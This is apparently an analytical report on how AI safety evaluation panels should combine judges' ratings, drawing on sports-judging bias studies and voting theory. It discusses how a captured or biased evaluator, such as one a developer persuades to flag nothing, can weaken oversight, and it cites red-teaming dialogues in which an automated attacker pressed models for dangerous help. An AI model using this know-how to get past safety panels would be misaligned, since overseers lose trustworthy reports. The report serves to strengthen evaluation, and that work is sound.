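Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, tested which effect was stronger. Anonymity kept him from identifying the compatriot judge's marks, so he measured the whole advantage a skater gained from having a compatriot on the panel, whether it came from that judge or from vote trading. He found that the bias grew by about 20 percent after the ISU introduced anonymity. The data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 and 23 from 2002 to 2004, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*.

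This doesn't prove that secrecy caused the increase, since the ISU introduced the random draw and larger panels at about the same time. But if secrecy disrupted vote trading, the benefit was too small to offset whatever increased bias. Zitzewitz recommended publishing every judge's marks in a database that outsiders could search. After the ISU ended anonymity, analysts used the first 15 months of published marks to measure how much individual judges favored skaters from their own countries.

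### What does dropping the extreme marks achieve?

Trimming can reduce bias by keeping a biased mark out of the result or by changing how judges mark. The first effect depends on the size of the bias, which researchers have measured well in gymnastics.

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) analysed about 106,000 marks from 21 competitions, including 2,636 that judges gave to compatriots. Gymnasts start from a maximum execution mark of 10 and lose points for faults. Judges disagree less about excellent routines than about mediocre ones, so a tenth of a point means more near the top of the scale. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of a judge's error is 0.24 points for a routine worth 8.0 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5. The paper therefore expressed each bias as a fraction of the standard deviation at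 that level (σ).

| Discipline | Home bias, all gymnasts | Home bias, top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43σ | 0.68σ |
| Women's artistic | 0.28σ | 0.55σ |
| Rhythmic | 0.34σ | 0.30σ (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25σ | 0.50σ |
| Acrobatic | None detected | None detected |
| Trampoline | None detected | None detected |

For the best men, the bias was worth 0.06 to 0.15 points per mark. Judges did not mark down their compatriots' closest rivals. Bias varied widely between individual judges, and a few had a home bias of two to three times σ. South Korean judges were much more biased than Dutch judges on average, but each country had both fair and biased judges.

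Trimming does little about a bias of typical size. If every judge's rating rises by one point, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median all rise by one point. When judges are otherwise alike, each accounts for an equal share of that rise on average, so a small bias in one of *n* judges shifts the result by about 1/*n* of the bias under any of the three rules. With five judges and independent normal errors, the average shifts are:

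| Bias of one judge | Mean | Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43σ | 0.086σ | 0.085σ | 0.084σ |
| 0.68σ | 0.14σ | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |
| 3σ | 0.60σ | 0.33σ | 0.29σ |

A slightly biased judge's mark often falls in the middle of the panel, where trimming doesn't remove it. Even when trimming does remove it, another judge's high mark that would have been dropped stays in the score. The rules for combining marks differ much only when one judge is flagrantly biased, and then dropping just the highest and lowest marks brings most of the benefit.

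Researchers disagree about whether judging panels should discard more extreme marks. Heiniger and Mercier advised the gymnastics federation to drop more marks or use the median in all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus and the federation can't avoid judges from the gymnasts' countries. Zitzewitz concluded in 2006 that ski jumping, and especially skating, already discarded extreme marks too aggressively, and that this may have encouraged vote trading. One possible reason is that a judge who can't move the result alone needs allies. For one judge with a typical home bias, the arithmetic supports Zitzewitz, because the median is less accurate than the trimmed mean and removes almost no additional bias. But a vote trade can leave a panel with two badly biased judges, and then the median does better.

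Heiniger and Mercier also recalculated the all-around finals in artistic gymnastics without the marks judges gave their compatriots. The ranking changed in 42 percent of the finals, and the podium changed in one. This overstates the effect of bias, because removing a fair judge's marks would also change some rankings. Acrobatic judges showed no bias even though their sport did not use the median, so the median may not explain the lack of bias in trampoline, which used it for each jump.

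Keeping compatriots off the panel is more effective. In the apparatus finals, where the federation tries to do this, judges marked a compatriot in 4 of 740 performances, against 330 of 1,990 in the all-around finals. Excluding compatriots doesn't fix ordinary mistakes, which Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, consider the larger problem in gymnastics. A routine contains many complex movements, so a judge's skill and training matter more than bias.

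### Dropping the fair judge

Trimming can also drop a fair judge's mark, if it is the highest or lowest on the panel, and keep the marks of more biased colleagues. *Assessing Judging Bias* (Emerson, Seltzer and Lin, 2009) found home bias in diving at the 2000 Olympics, where seven judges marked each dive. In Fox News' *Removing judges bias proves to be Olympic size challenge*, Emerson criticised trimming using the example of a Chinese judge at that event who showed the least sign of favouring any country.

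Osório (2016), in *Judgement and Ranking*, argues that dropping the two extreme marks from a panel of three to five loses too much information, and proposes giving every mark some weight. In a panel of *n* judges, a judge's weight is the sum of the other judges' distances from the mean, divided by *n* − 1 times the sum of all the distances. For the danger ratings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the mean is 4.2 and the distances are 2.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 4.8, totalling 9.6. The 9 gets a weight of 4.8/(4 × 9.6), or 12.5 percent, instead of the 20 percent it has in the mean, and the weighted average is 3.8. A panel can penalise distant marks more heavily by raising all the distances to a higher power.

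Osório reports that the rule corrects the home bias in the diving scores. A refined version of the method produced corrections too small to clearly support awarding different medals.

Under a heavy penalty, the rule can lower the panel's result when a judge raises a mark. This should disqualify it for a safety panel, because a judge who raised a danger rating could make the system look safer. Osório gives the example of marks of 5, 6 and 6.9. With the heaviest possible penalty, the 5 drops out because it is furthest from the mean, and the result is 6.45. If the third judge raises the 6.9 to 7.1, that mark becomes the furthest from the mean and drops out instead, and the result falls to 5.5.

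### Do judges behave better when extremes don't count?

Krumer and colleagues tested whether trimming changes how judges score freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five scores. The ski federation then moved to six judges, and occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The study covers 29,383 scores from 2012/13 to 2023/24. It compares scores from judges of the skier's own country with those from the other judges of the same run, adjusting for how strict each judge was in each season.

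| | Home bias before trimming | Home bias with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| All competitions | 0.365 points | 0.125 points |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 |

Judges also became less likely to give a compatriot the highest score on the panel. Before the change, they did so in 28 percent of runs, compared with a fair share of 20 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 19 percent of runs for men and 21 percent for women, compared with a fair share of 17 percent.

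Adding a sixth judge can reduce the measured bias by at most 20 percent if nobody changes their marking, so the larger panel alone could not have produced a drop of two thirds. But the drop of 0.240 points has a standard error of 0.168, so it could be chance. The drop in men's finals is statistically significant, but the bias in women's finals hardly changed.

Other things changed as well. About a season after the rule change, software began alerting the head judge to large gaps between scores. Of the 55 judges in the study, 29 worked before the rule change and 38 after it, but only 12 worked in both periods, so the later judges may simply have been fairer. Snowboard halfpipe has always trimmed its scores and could have served as a comparison group, but the study doesn't use it as one.

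Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. As Krumer and colleagues report, Puppe and Rollmann found in 2021 that people voted honestly more often under the median than under the mean. In 2023, Louis and colleagues found that people misreported under every degree of trimming, but by less when the rule trimmed more. Participants in both experiments divided a budget between projects they valued differently, whereas a panel is supposed to estimate one shared truth.

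Judges' concern for their reputations may explain the effect in skiing. The official results show which scores were dropped, so everyone can see whose scores fell outside the accepted range. A judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to give scores close to the others'.

### How these sports combine scores now

All these sports now reduce the influence of extreme marks.

| Sport | Current rule |
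|---|---|
| Figure skating | For each element and each overall quality, drop the highest and lowest of nine marks and average the other seven |
| Ski jumping | Drop the highest and lowest of five style marks and add the other three |
| Diving, individual events | Drop the two highest and two lowest of seven marks, add the other three and multiply by the dive's difficulty |
| Artistic gymnastics, execution | Average the middle three marks |
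| Freeski halfpipe | Drop the highest and lowest of six or seven scores and average the rest |

The rules haven't ended disputes. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, the French judge's marks in the free dance favoured the French couple, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron, by 7.71 points, as Lenta.ru reported in *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026). The couple won gold ahead of the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates.

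After its congress that year, the ISU appointed its first heads of officials, Emilie Billow for figure skating and Nathalie Lambert for speed skating. Billow described her plans for judges' education, accountability and use of technology in Kellar (2026), *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*. In October 2026, Leena Laaksonen, who chairs the technical committee for single and pair skating, said the ISU was discussing whether to let skaters challenge their marks, which they currently can't do. She said such a system would need clear rules and more consultation.

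A challenge can correct a specific error that trimming might miss. But athletes have little reason to contest marks that are too generous. If AI developers could challenge a safety panel's risk ratings, they would contest the high ones, and a rating that was too low would stand unless someone else could challenge it.

Sanctions are harder to assess because none of these studies isolates their effect. They also don't always last. A Chinese judge whom the ISU had found guilty of overmarking a Chinese pair at the 2018 Olympics returned as a technical official in 2022, according to The Berkeley High Jacket, a school newspaper.

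### How much of this applies to AI safety panels?

The findings on how judges are selected probably apply best to AI evaluation. A developer that chooses its own evaluators is in a similar position to the national skating federations, which picked the judges most likely to favour their athletes. An independent body could instead choose the evaluators and exclude those with ties to the developer. The case for publishing each evaluator's ratings also applies, though the evidence comes from one sport that changed several things at once.

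Measuring bias is much harder for a panel of human experts than for a sport. Suppose a judge underrates one company's models by 0.43σ, as much as the average judge in men's gymnastics overrates compatriots. Even if the panel already knew how strict the judge usually is, it would have to compare the judge with four independent colleagues on about 53 of the company's models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. At four models a year, this would take about 13 years. AI judges can rate 53 transcripts in an afternoon, so a panel can test them for bias before using them.

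Sports also have a better way to find out who was right, because officials can review a gymnastics routine on video afterwards. Heiniger and Mercier had too few of these reviews, so they used the panel's median as the true mark. They acknowledge that a judge whom their method flags as biased may just have disagreed with the others. In a safety panel, the same method would count a judge as unreliable for repeatedly noticing real dangers that colleagues missed.

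The pressure to conform is another reason for caution. If freeski judges moved their scores closer to the panel's to avoid having them deleted, this reduced favouritism somewhat and probably did little harm. A safety judge under the same pressure might lower a 9 to a 5, and the panel would lose the warning before it applied any rule for combining the ratings.

A lone harsh mark also matters much less in sport. In one of the halfpipe results that Krumer and colleagues reproduce, six judges gave a skier's third run 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. The rule dropped the 42 and one of the 60s, so the run scored 56.75 instead of 54.83. Only the best run counts, and the skier had scored 92.50 on an earlier one, so the reason for the 42 made no difference.

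## How many judges should it take to raise an alarm?

A safety panel's two possible errors are rarely equally harmful. Passing a dangerous model may do far more harm than adding safeguards to a safe one, so a panel may want to raise an alarm even when most of its judges see no danger. The best number of judges to require for an alarm depends on how reliable the judges are, how common dangerous systems are, and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to raise a false alarm.

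Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied how a group should vote when its members share a goal but sometimes misjudge the facts. Their *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) covered rules that treat both possible answers alike. Their *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984) added the prior probability of each answer and the harm from each error, but still assumed that a judge is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Safety judges often aren't, so the derivation below follows Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (2002), which drops that assumption.

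### What a flag is worth

Suppose each judge flags a dangerous system with probability *t* and a safe one with probability *f*, independently of the others, and a share π of all systems is dangerous. If *k* of *n* judges raise a flag, the odds that the system is dangerous are

π/(1 − π) × (*t*/*f*)^*k* × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))^(*n* − *k*).

Each flag multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*, and each judge who stays silent multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), which is less than 1. If a miss costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, an alarm pays when *c* times these odds is at least 1. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the best quota, which is the smallest whole number *k* that is at least

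[*n* ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*)) + ln((1 − π)/π) − ln *c*] / ln[*t*(1 − *f*)/(*f*(1 − *t*))].

If five judges each flag 60 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, and 5 percent of systems are dangerous, the odds that a given system is dangerous start at 1 to 19. Each flag multiplies those odds by 6, and each judge who doesn't flag the system multiplies them by 4/9.

| Flags out of five | Chance that the system is dangerous | An alarm pays if a miss costs at least |
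|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 1,096 false alarms |
| 1 | 1.2% | 81 false alarms |
| 2 | 14% | 6 false alarms |
| 3 | 69% | 0.45 false alarms |
| 4 | 97% | 0.03 false alarms |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the panel should require three flags to raise an alarm. It should require two if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and one if a miss is 100 times as bad. If a miss is more than 1,096 times as bad, every system should get the safeguards, even if no judge flags it.

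In the panel that rated a model 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, only one judge reached the threshold of 5. With judges like these, that single flag leaves the chance of danger at 1.2 percent, which is lower than the 5 percent before anyone voted, because the four silent judges outweigh it. A one-vote quota can still be right, but only for a panel that would accept 81 false alarms to prevent one miss. (This calculation uses only the flag, and ignores that the rating was a 9 and not a 5.)

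The next table shows what the three quotas do to 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous.

| Flags needed | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% | 0.5 | 389 |
| Two | 91% | 8% | 4.4 | 77 |
| Three | 68% | 1% | 15.9 | 8 |

Lowering the threshold from three flags to two prevents 11.5 misses and adds 69 false alarms, or six for each miss prevented. Lowering it from two to one prevents only 3.8 more misses and adds 312 false alarms, or 81 for each. A panel of this kind that adopts majority rule is therefore, in effect, treating a miss as no worse than six false alarms.

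### What moves the quota

The rarer dangerous systems are, the more flags it takes to make an alarm worthwhile. If 1 percent of systems were dangerous instead of 5, the best quotas for the three cost ratios would be four, three and two. If 20 percent were dangerous, the best quotas would be three, one and one.

The quota is low in the main example partly because these judges miss many dangerous systems but seldom flag safe ones, so a flag is stronger evidence than silence. Judges who are right 80 percent of the time about both dangerous and safe systems would need quotas of four, three and two. Under Nitzan and Paroush's formula, a simple majority is optimal for such judges when the rarity of danger exactly offsets the greater harm of a miss. At a prior of 5 percent, this happens when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

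Panel size matters too, because every extra judge is another chance of a false flag. With the original judges and a prior of 5 percent, the best quotas are:

| Judges | Equal costs | Miss 20 times as costly | Miss 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On average, the quota rises by one for about every three judges added, so letting any one judge stop a release may suit a panel of three but be a mistake for a panel of nine. This assumes that the judges' errors are independent. When judges tend to overlook the same things, four judges raising no alarm is less reassuring than the formula implies.

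### Fourteen judges who approve too easily

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested quotas on AI judges that leaned strongly towards approval in *Beyond Consensus*. They gave AI models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked for feedback to help the students fix them. Fourteen models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and about 7.5 percent was invalid, usually because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't there. In this report's terms, invalid feedback is the danger and a vote of "invalid" is a flag.

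Most of the judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16 percent of the valid feedback. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, a judge could accept nearly everything and still have high overall accuracy.

Majority rule caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback items. The best quota, four flags out of 14, caught 30.9 percent and wrongly rejected 4.5 percent of valid items. Rejecting any item that a single judge flagged would not have solved the problem either. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, and the rule could have rejected up to 42 percent of the valid items, since the judges unanimously approved only 58 percent of them. The judges must have tended to miss the same invalid items, because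 if 14 independent judges each caught a fifth of them, only about 4 percent would get past all 14.

Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four flags was the best quota. Unlike a safety panel, they were also using it to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and in such an estimate misses and false alarms cancel out. With a quota of four, the panel missed invalid items amounting to about 5.2 percent of all feedback and wrongly rejected valid items amounting to about 4.2 percent. Its estimate was therefore only about one point too high, although it got nearly one item in ten wrong. These errors don't cancel out when a panel is deciding about one model. If a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the best quota on the same data would probably be lower than four.

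The four-flag veto handled missing votes better than the majority rule. The judges failed to return a usable answer 9.7 percent of the time. The majority rule in this study required eight votes of "valid", so a missing vote counted against the feedback, and the rule's worst estimate for any of the six models was off by 14.8 points. After the team repaired most of the missing answers, that error fell to 4.8 points. The veto's estimates hardly changed, because it counts a missing vote as no flag, and its worst error after the repair was 2.8 points. Counting a missing vote as no flag works when nearly all the items are fine, but a safety panel should try to obtain the vote before it clears a system.

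With labels, the team could do better than any quota. They used a regression to estimate each judge's detection and false-alarm rates from five labelled models, then predicted the sixth to within 1.2 points.

### One dissenter against two

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, compared majority rule with two kinds of veto on a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. The three models read a claim and the evidence that human annotators had collected on it, then judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The serious error was to pick a side when the evidence conflicted. The first veto, "conflict if any", made the panel report a conflict if at least one judge saw one. The second, the validator veto, used a separate run of Claude Haiku 4.5 that split the claim into parts without seeing the panel's votes. If that run found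 mixed evidence on an important part, its finding overruled a one-sided verdict.

| Rule | Picked a side on 150 conflicting claims | Correct on 100 clear claims | Share of one-sided verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 18.7% | 78% | 31.0% |
| Conflict if any | 10.0% | 67% | 23.0% |
| Validator veto | 10.0% | 65% | 22.6% |
| Majority with average confidence of at least 90% | 10.7% | 65% | 20.7% |

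Both vetoes nearly halved the serious error but lowered accuracy on clear claims by 11 to 13 points. Xu got almost the same tradeoff without a veto (last row) by accepting a one-sided majority verdict only when the judges were confident, which weakens the case for the vetoes. Each of these rules makes the panel more cautious, and none is clearly better than the others at picking out the right cases.

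Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common claims with conflicting evidence are. Xu deliberately included many of them, but in the collection's development set, only 38 of 500 claims have conflicting evidence and 427 are clear. At those rates, "conflict if any" would prevent about 7 serious errors per 1,000 claims and lose about 94 correct verdicts, or roughly 14 for each error prevented. That may be a good trade-off in safety work but a terrible one in a newsroom.

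Xu also looked at 27 serious errors by the majority that had a full set of votes. In 13 of them, two judges had outvoted a third who declined to pick a side. In the other 14, all three judges picked the same side, so no quota could have helped.

Xu tested newer models one at a time, and later asked each in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 7.5 and 11.6 percent, respectively, of the clear claims they had judged correctly. Two other models did too poorly on a check of the question itself for their answers to count. For the first two, asking a separate yes-or-no question about danger signs would probably raise detection and add fewer false alarms than lowering the quota would.

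### When one judge is enough, someone will be wrong

Critics of vetoes can point to the unilateralist's curse, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes for groups in which any member can act alone. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because everyone's estimate contains some error and the most optimistic member decides.

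If an action's true value is *V*, which is negative, and each of *N* people acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an estimate's error is below *x*. Suppose that putting safeguards on a certain model would do more harm than good, by an amount equal to the standard deviation of the judges' errors. With normal errors, one judge would still call for safeguards 16 percent of the time, and at least one of five would do so 58 percent of the time. If it took two judges, the figure would be 18 percent, and with majority rule 3 percent.

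Bostrom and colleagues regard a veto as the same problem in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can block a resolution that the other four consider good for everyone. A safety panel will stop too many releases if any one judge can stop a release, and it will raise too few alarms if any one judge can stop an alarm.

The curse is strongest when judges flag a system because they think it ought to have safeguards. The quota formula assumes that judges report only whether they see signs of danger, because the quota already accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the judges weigh this too, the panel counts it twice. In the main example, where a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a judge working alone who saw no signs of danger would still put the chance of danger at 2.3 percent, and so would want safeguards on every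 system. Five such judges would always flag, which would make their votes worthless. Judges should be instructed to report what they found and leave the decision about safeguards to the rule.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can act alone should first share their data and reasoning or, if they can't share, hold themselves to a higher standard. In their model, where both the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. A panel can apply a higher standard by raising the bar for what counts as a flag. Judges should share their data and reasoning only after they have submitted their flags, because one misleading message can sway most of them at once, as in Hu and Qu's experiment.

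### Judges who ask when their vote matters

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, raised a different objection, about juries that must be unanimous to convict. Under that rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence may reason that, if the others have all voted to convict, they are probably right, and so vote guilty too. If jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful acquittals and many of the wrongful convictions it is meant to prevent.

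A one-vote veto is the reverse case, since the panel must then be unanimous to call a system safe. Quota rules prevent manipulation by judges who know which result they want, because those judges gain nothing from a false vote. This kind of strategic voting is different because all the judges want the correct result, but would change their minds about which result that is if they learned how the others had voted.

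In the main example, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. The next table shows what a judge should conclude when their vote changes the result, assuming the other four vote honestly.

| Flags needed | The vote decides when | Chance of danger if the judge saw signs of it | Chance of danger if the judge saw none | Best vote |
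|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No one else flags | 1.2% | 0.09% | Never flag |
| Two | One other judge flags | 14% | 1.2% | Honest |
| Three | Two others flag | 69% | 14% | Always flag |

Under the one-vote veto, a judge who sees signs of danger has a reason to keep quiet, because the vote matters only if the other four judges saw nothing. If everyone reasons this way, judges who see danger end up flagging it 69 percent of the time. The panel then misses 7 percent of dangerous systems instead of 1 percent, while its false alarm rate falls only from 41 to 30 percent. Majority rule instead gives judges a reason to flag systems in which they saw nothing wrong.

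Judges do best by voting honestly only under the two-vote quota, which is also the quota the formula recommends at this cost ratio. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that when every vote counts equally, honest voting is rational only under the best quota. If the judges are also equally skilled, honest voting is always rational under the best quota, a result they credit to Austen-Smith and Banks. Strategic voting is therefore an argument against a veto only when a veto is the wrong quota. At 100 times the cost, the best quota is one flag, and judges can report honestly under it.

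The reply relies on Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's assumption that all judges agree on how bad each kind of error is. A judge who minds false alarms more than the panel does may still hold back a flag. Also, when judges differ in accuracy, the weakest may have reason to misreport even under the best quota. In one of their two-judge examples, one judge is nearly always right, the other is never wrong, and a tie goes to the answer that was likelier beforehand. The weaker judge does best by always voting for the less likely answer, because the other judge's vote then decides the outcome.

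People do reason somewhat like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six made jury-like decisions. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions differed from what the theory predicted. Not telling judges the quota makes this reasoning harder, which is easy to do with AI judges but nearly impossible with human experts who serve for years.

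### One biased judge

A low quota also gives a lot of power to a judge who flags everything, whether from bias, a misread scale or an outside interest. A high quota is vulnerable to a judge whom a developer has persuaded to flag nothing. The table shows the effect of replacing one of the five judges in the main example with such a judge.

| Flags needed | False alarms, all judges sound | False alarms, one judge always flags | Danger caught, all judges sound | Danger caught, one judge never flags |
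|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Two | 8% | 34% | 91% | 82% |
| Three | 1% | 5% | 68% | 48% |

If a single flag is enough to raise an alarm, a judge who always flags makes the rest of the panel irrelevant. That judge still quadruples the false alarms when two flags are required, but can't raise one alone.

Which columns matter most depends on where the pressure comes from. Dewan makes this argument in *When Consensus Acquits* about the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases. A ruler who corrupted such a court usually wanted a conviction, so the procedure favored acquittal. A majority of one could acquit, but a conviction required a majority of two. A unanimous vote to convict set the accused free, because a corrupted court would convict unanimously.

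Pressure on an AI safety panel is more likely to favour a clean result, so a unanimous all-clear is the suspicious outcome. Suppose one panel in ten is captured and reports no flags whatever the truth. In the main example, the chance of danger after a vote with no flags would then be 0.9 percent instead of 0.09 percent. Dewan's reasoning supports requiring few votes to raise an alarm and more to withdraw it. It would support the reverse for a panel whose members could profit from alarms, for instance by selling safeguards.

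### Two flags, or one flag and a test

Requiring two votes to raise the alarm addresses much of the objection to vetoes. In the main example, it cuts the false-alarm rate from 41 to 8 percent and still catches 91 percent of dangerous systems, and no judge can raise the alarm alone. Two votes can also remain the best quota when the estimates of the judges' accuracy are wrong. With five judges, a prior of 5 percent and a miss counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this holds if the judges' detection rate is anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, or if their false-alarm rate is anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. A panel of human experts will rarely know its rates more precisely than these ranges.

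But under a two-vote quota, a real danger that only one judge finds raises no alarm. A panel can instead run a follow-up test after one flag, and raise the alarm only if a second judge also flags the system or the test is positive. Suppose the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, independently of the judges.

| Rule | Danger caught | False alarms | Systems tested, per 1,000 |
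|---|---|---|---|
| One flag raises the alarm | 99% | 41% | 0 |
| Two flags raise the alarm | 91% | 8% | 0 |
| One flag leads to a test, two raise the alarm | 98% | 11% | 315 |

The combined rule catches nearly as much as the one-vote veto and raises about a quarter as many false alarms, but it requires a test for almost a third of all systems. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the combined rule beats the best simple quota as long as having to run a test is less than about three quarters as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, having to run a test must be less than about an eighth as bad as a false alarm.

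The follow-up also weakens the unilateralist's curse and gives strategic judges less reason to hold back, because a mistaken flag now leads to a delay rather than a final decision. Someone still has to decide what happens to the system in the meantime, since the flag won't delay a release if the developer can go ahead while the test runs. The test also has to produce new evidence. If the panel just shows the same transcript to a sixth AI model, that model may miss what the other four missed, and the panel could then dismiss the one judge who was right.

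## Is a lone high rating a warning or an error?

If five judges rate a model's danger 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, how the panel should treat the 9 depends on why the fifth judge disagrees. The judge may have made a random error, such as reading the scale upside down. The judge may be stricter and rate every model higher than the others would. The judge may agree with the others about what the model did but not about whether the risk is acceptable. Or the judge may know something the others don't.

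Three kinds of further data help to separate these causes:

| Cause of the 9 | The judge rates the same case again | The judge's ratings of other models | The judge's written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually closer to the others | Mostly in line with the others | Vague, or based on a misreading |
| Stricter scale | High again | High for nearly every model, in much the same order | Cites the same facts as the others |
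| Different view of acceptable risk | High again | High for one kind of risk | Cites the same facts but a different standard |
| Knowledge the others lack | High again | Mostly in line with the others | Cites a fact the others can check |

A panel can easily get repeat ratings from an AI judge by starting a fresh conversation. Human judges remember their earlier ratings, so the panel has to wait or disguise the case. A panel needs only a modest number of shared cases to detect a judge with a strict scale. If judges' errors have a standard deviation of σ, about ten cases give the panel an 80 percent chance of noticing that one judge rates a full σ higher than the other four.

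Test items with known answers show whether a judge's alarms tend to be right. Suppose a panel slips in ten systems it knows are safe. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent will flag at least four of them only about 1 percent of the time, while a judge who flags half of all safe systems will flag at least four 83 percent of the time. Such items can't settle a dispute about acceptable risk, because the judges in such a dispute disagree about the right answer.

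The reason for a lone high rating can greatly change the estimated chance of danger. In the earlier quota example, one flag out of five left only a 1.2 percent chance of danger, because the four judges who raised no flag outweighed the one who did. But their silence is evidence only if they could have seen the problem. If only the fifth judge ran the test that exposed it, the panel should ignore the other four on this point, and the chance of danger is 24 percent.

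### A strict scale or a strict standard?

One judge in *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), probably just used the scale differently. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 dialogues in which an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous help, and 50 answers to hazardous technical questions. One expert consistently gave lower scores than the other two. This expert gave the models' defences an average of 51 out of 100, while the others gave 62 and 63, and scored the harmfulness of the answers at 36, while the others gave 44 and 46.

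High scores are good on the defence scale and bad on the harm scale, so the "strict" expert was more worried than the others about the models' defences and less worried about their answers. That looks like a habit of giving low marks rather than caution. The expert also scored in steps of five and never gave a harm total above 75. A judge who scores this way would never trigger a threshold of 80, however dangerous the answer. When Jin and colleagues stretched this expert's harm scores to the full range, agreement among the three rose from 0.853 to 0.907.

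Those figures are intraclass correlations (ICC), which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + judge variance + remaining variance).

Judge variance is the part due to some judges being stricter overall. The remaining variance includes both random errors and disagreements about particular items.

Rescaling works only if the judge's bias is the same for safe and unsafe items. In *FUSE*, the main AI judge, GPT-4o mini, on average scored the models' defences 24 points more favourably than the experts did. But the median gap was 3.5 points for dialogues that most experts considered safe and 46 for those they considered unsafe. Subtracting 24 points from every score would still leave a typical unsafe dialogue's score 22 points too favourable.

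Human experts can disagree far more than these three did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. They practised together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly it stated the AI's limits. The ICC was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every factor and 0.27 overall. Averaging their scores raised it only to 0.53.

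Jafari and colleagues report that three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their ratings were an average of 0.60 points from the three-person mean for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. The average distance was also 0.60 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists' low agreement on every topic is a more serious finding.

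Interviews helped explain why. On the factor for stating the AI's limits, one psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. C explained that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Without these explanations, C might seem to have a strict scale, like the expert in *FUSE*. Because A and C were applying different standards, averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3 that represents neither expert's judgment.

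A panel could settle much of this dispute by deciding, before rating begins, whether a response needs an explicit reminder. It could also record whether the reminder is present, since judges can agree that it is missing even if they disagree about how much that matters.

The study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was random, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once. Jafari and colleagues also interpret Expert C's high scores for potential harm as a sign that C saw more danger, but their rubric defines 5 as the best score on every factor, so by that definition C saw the least harm.

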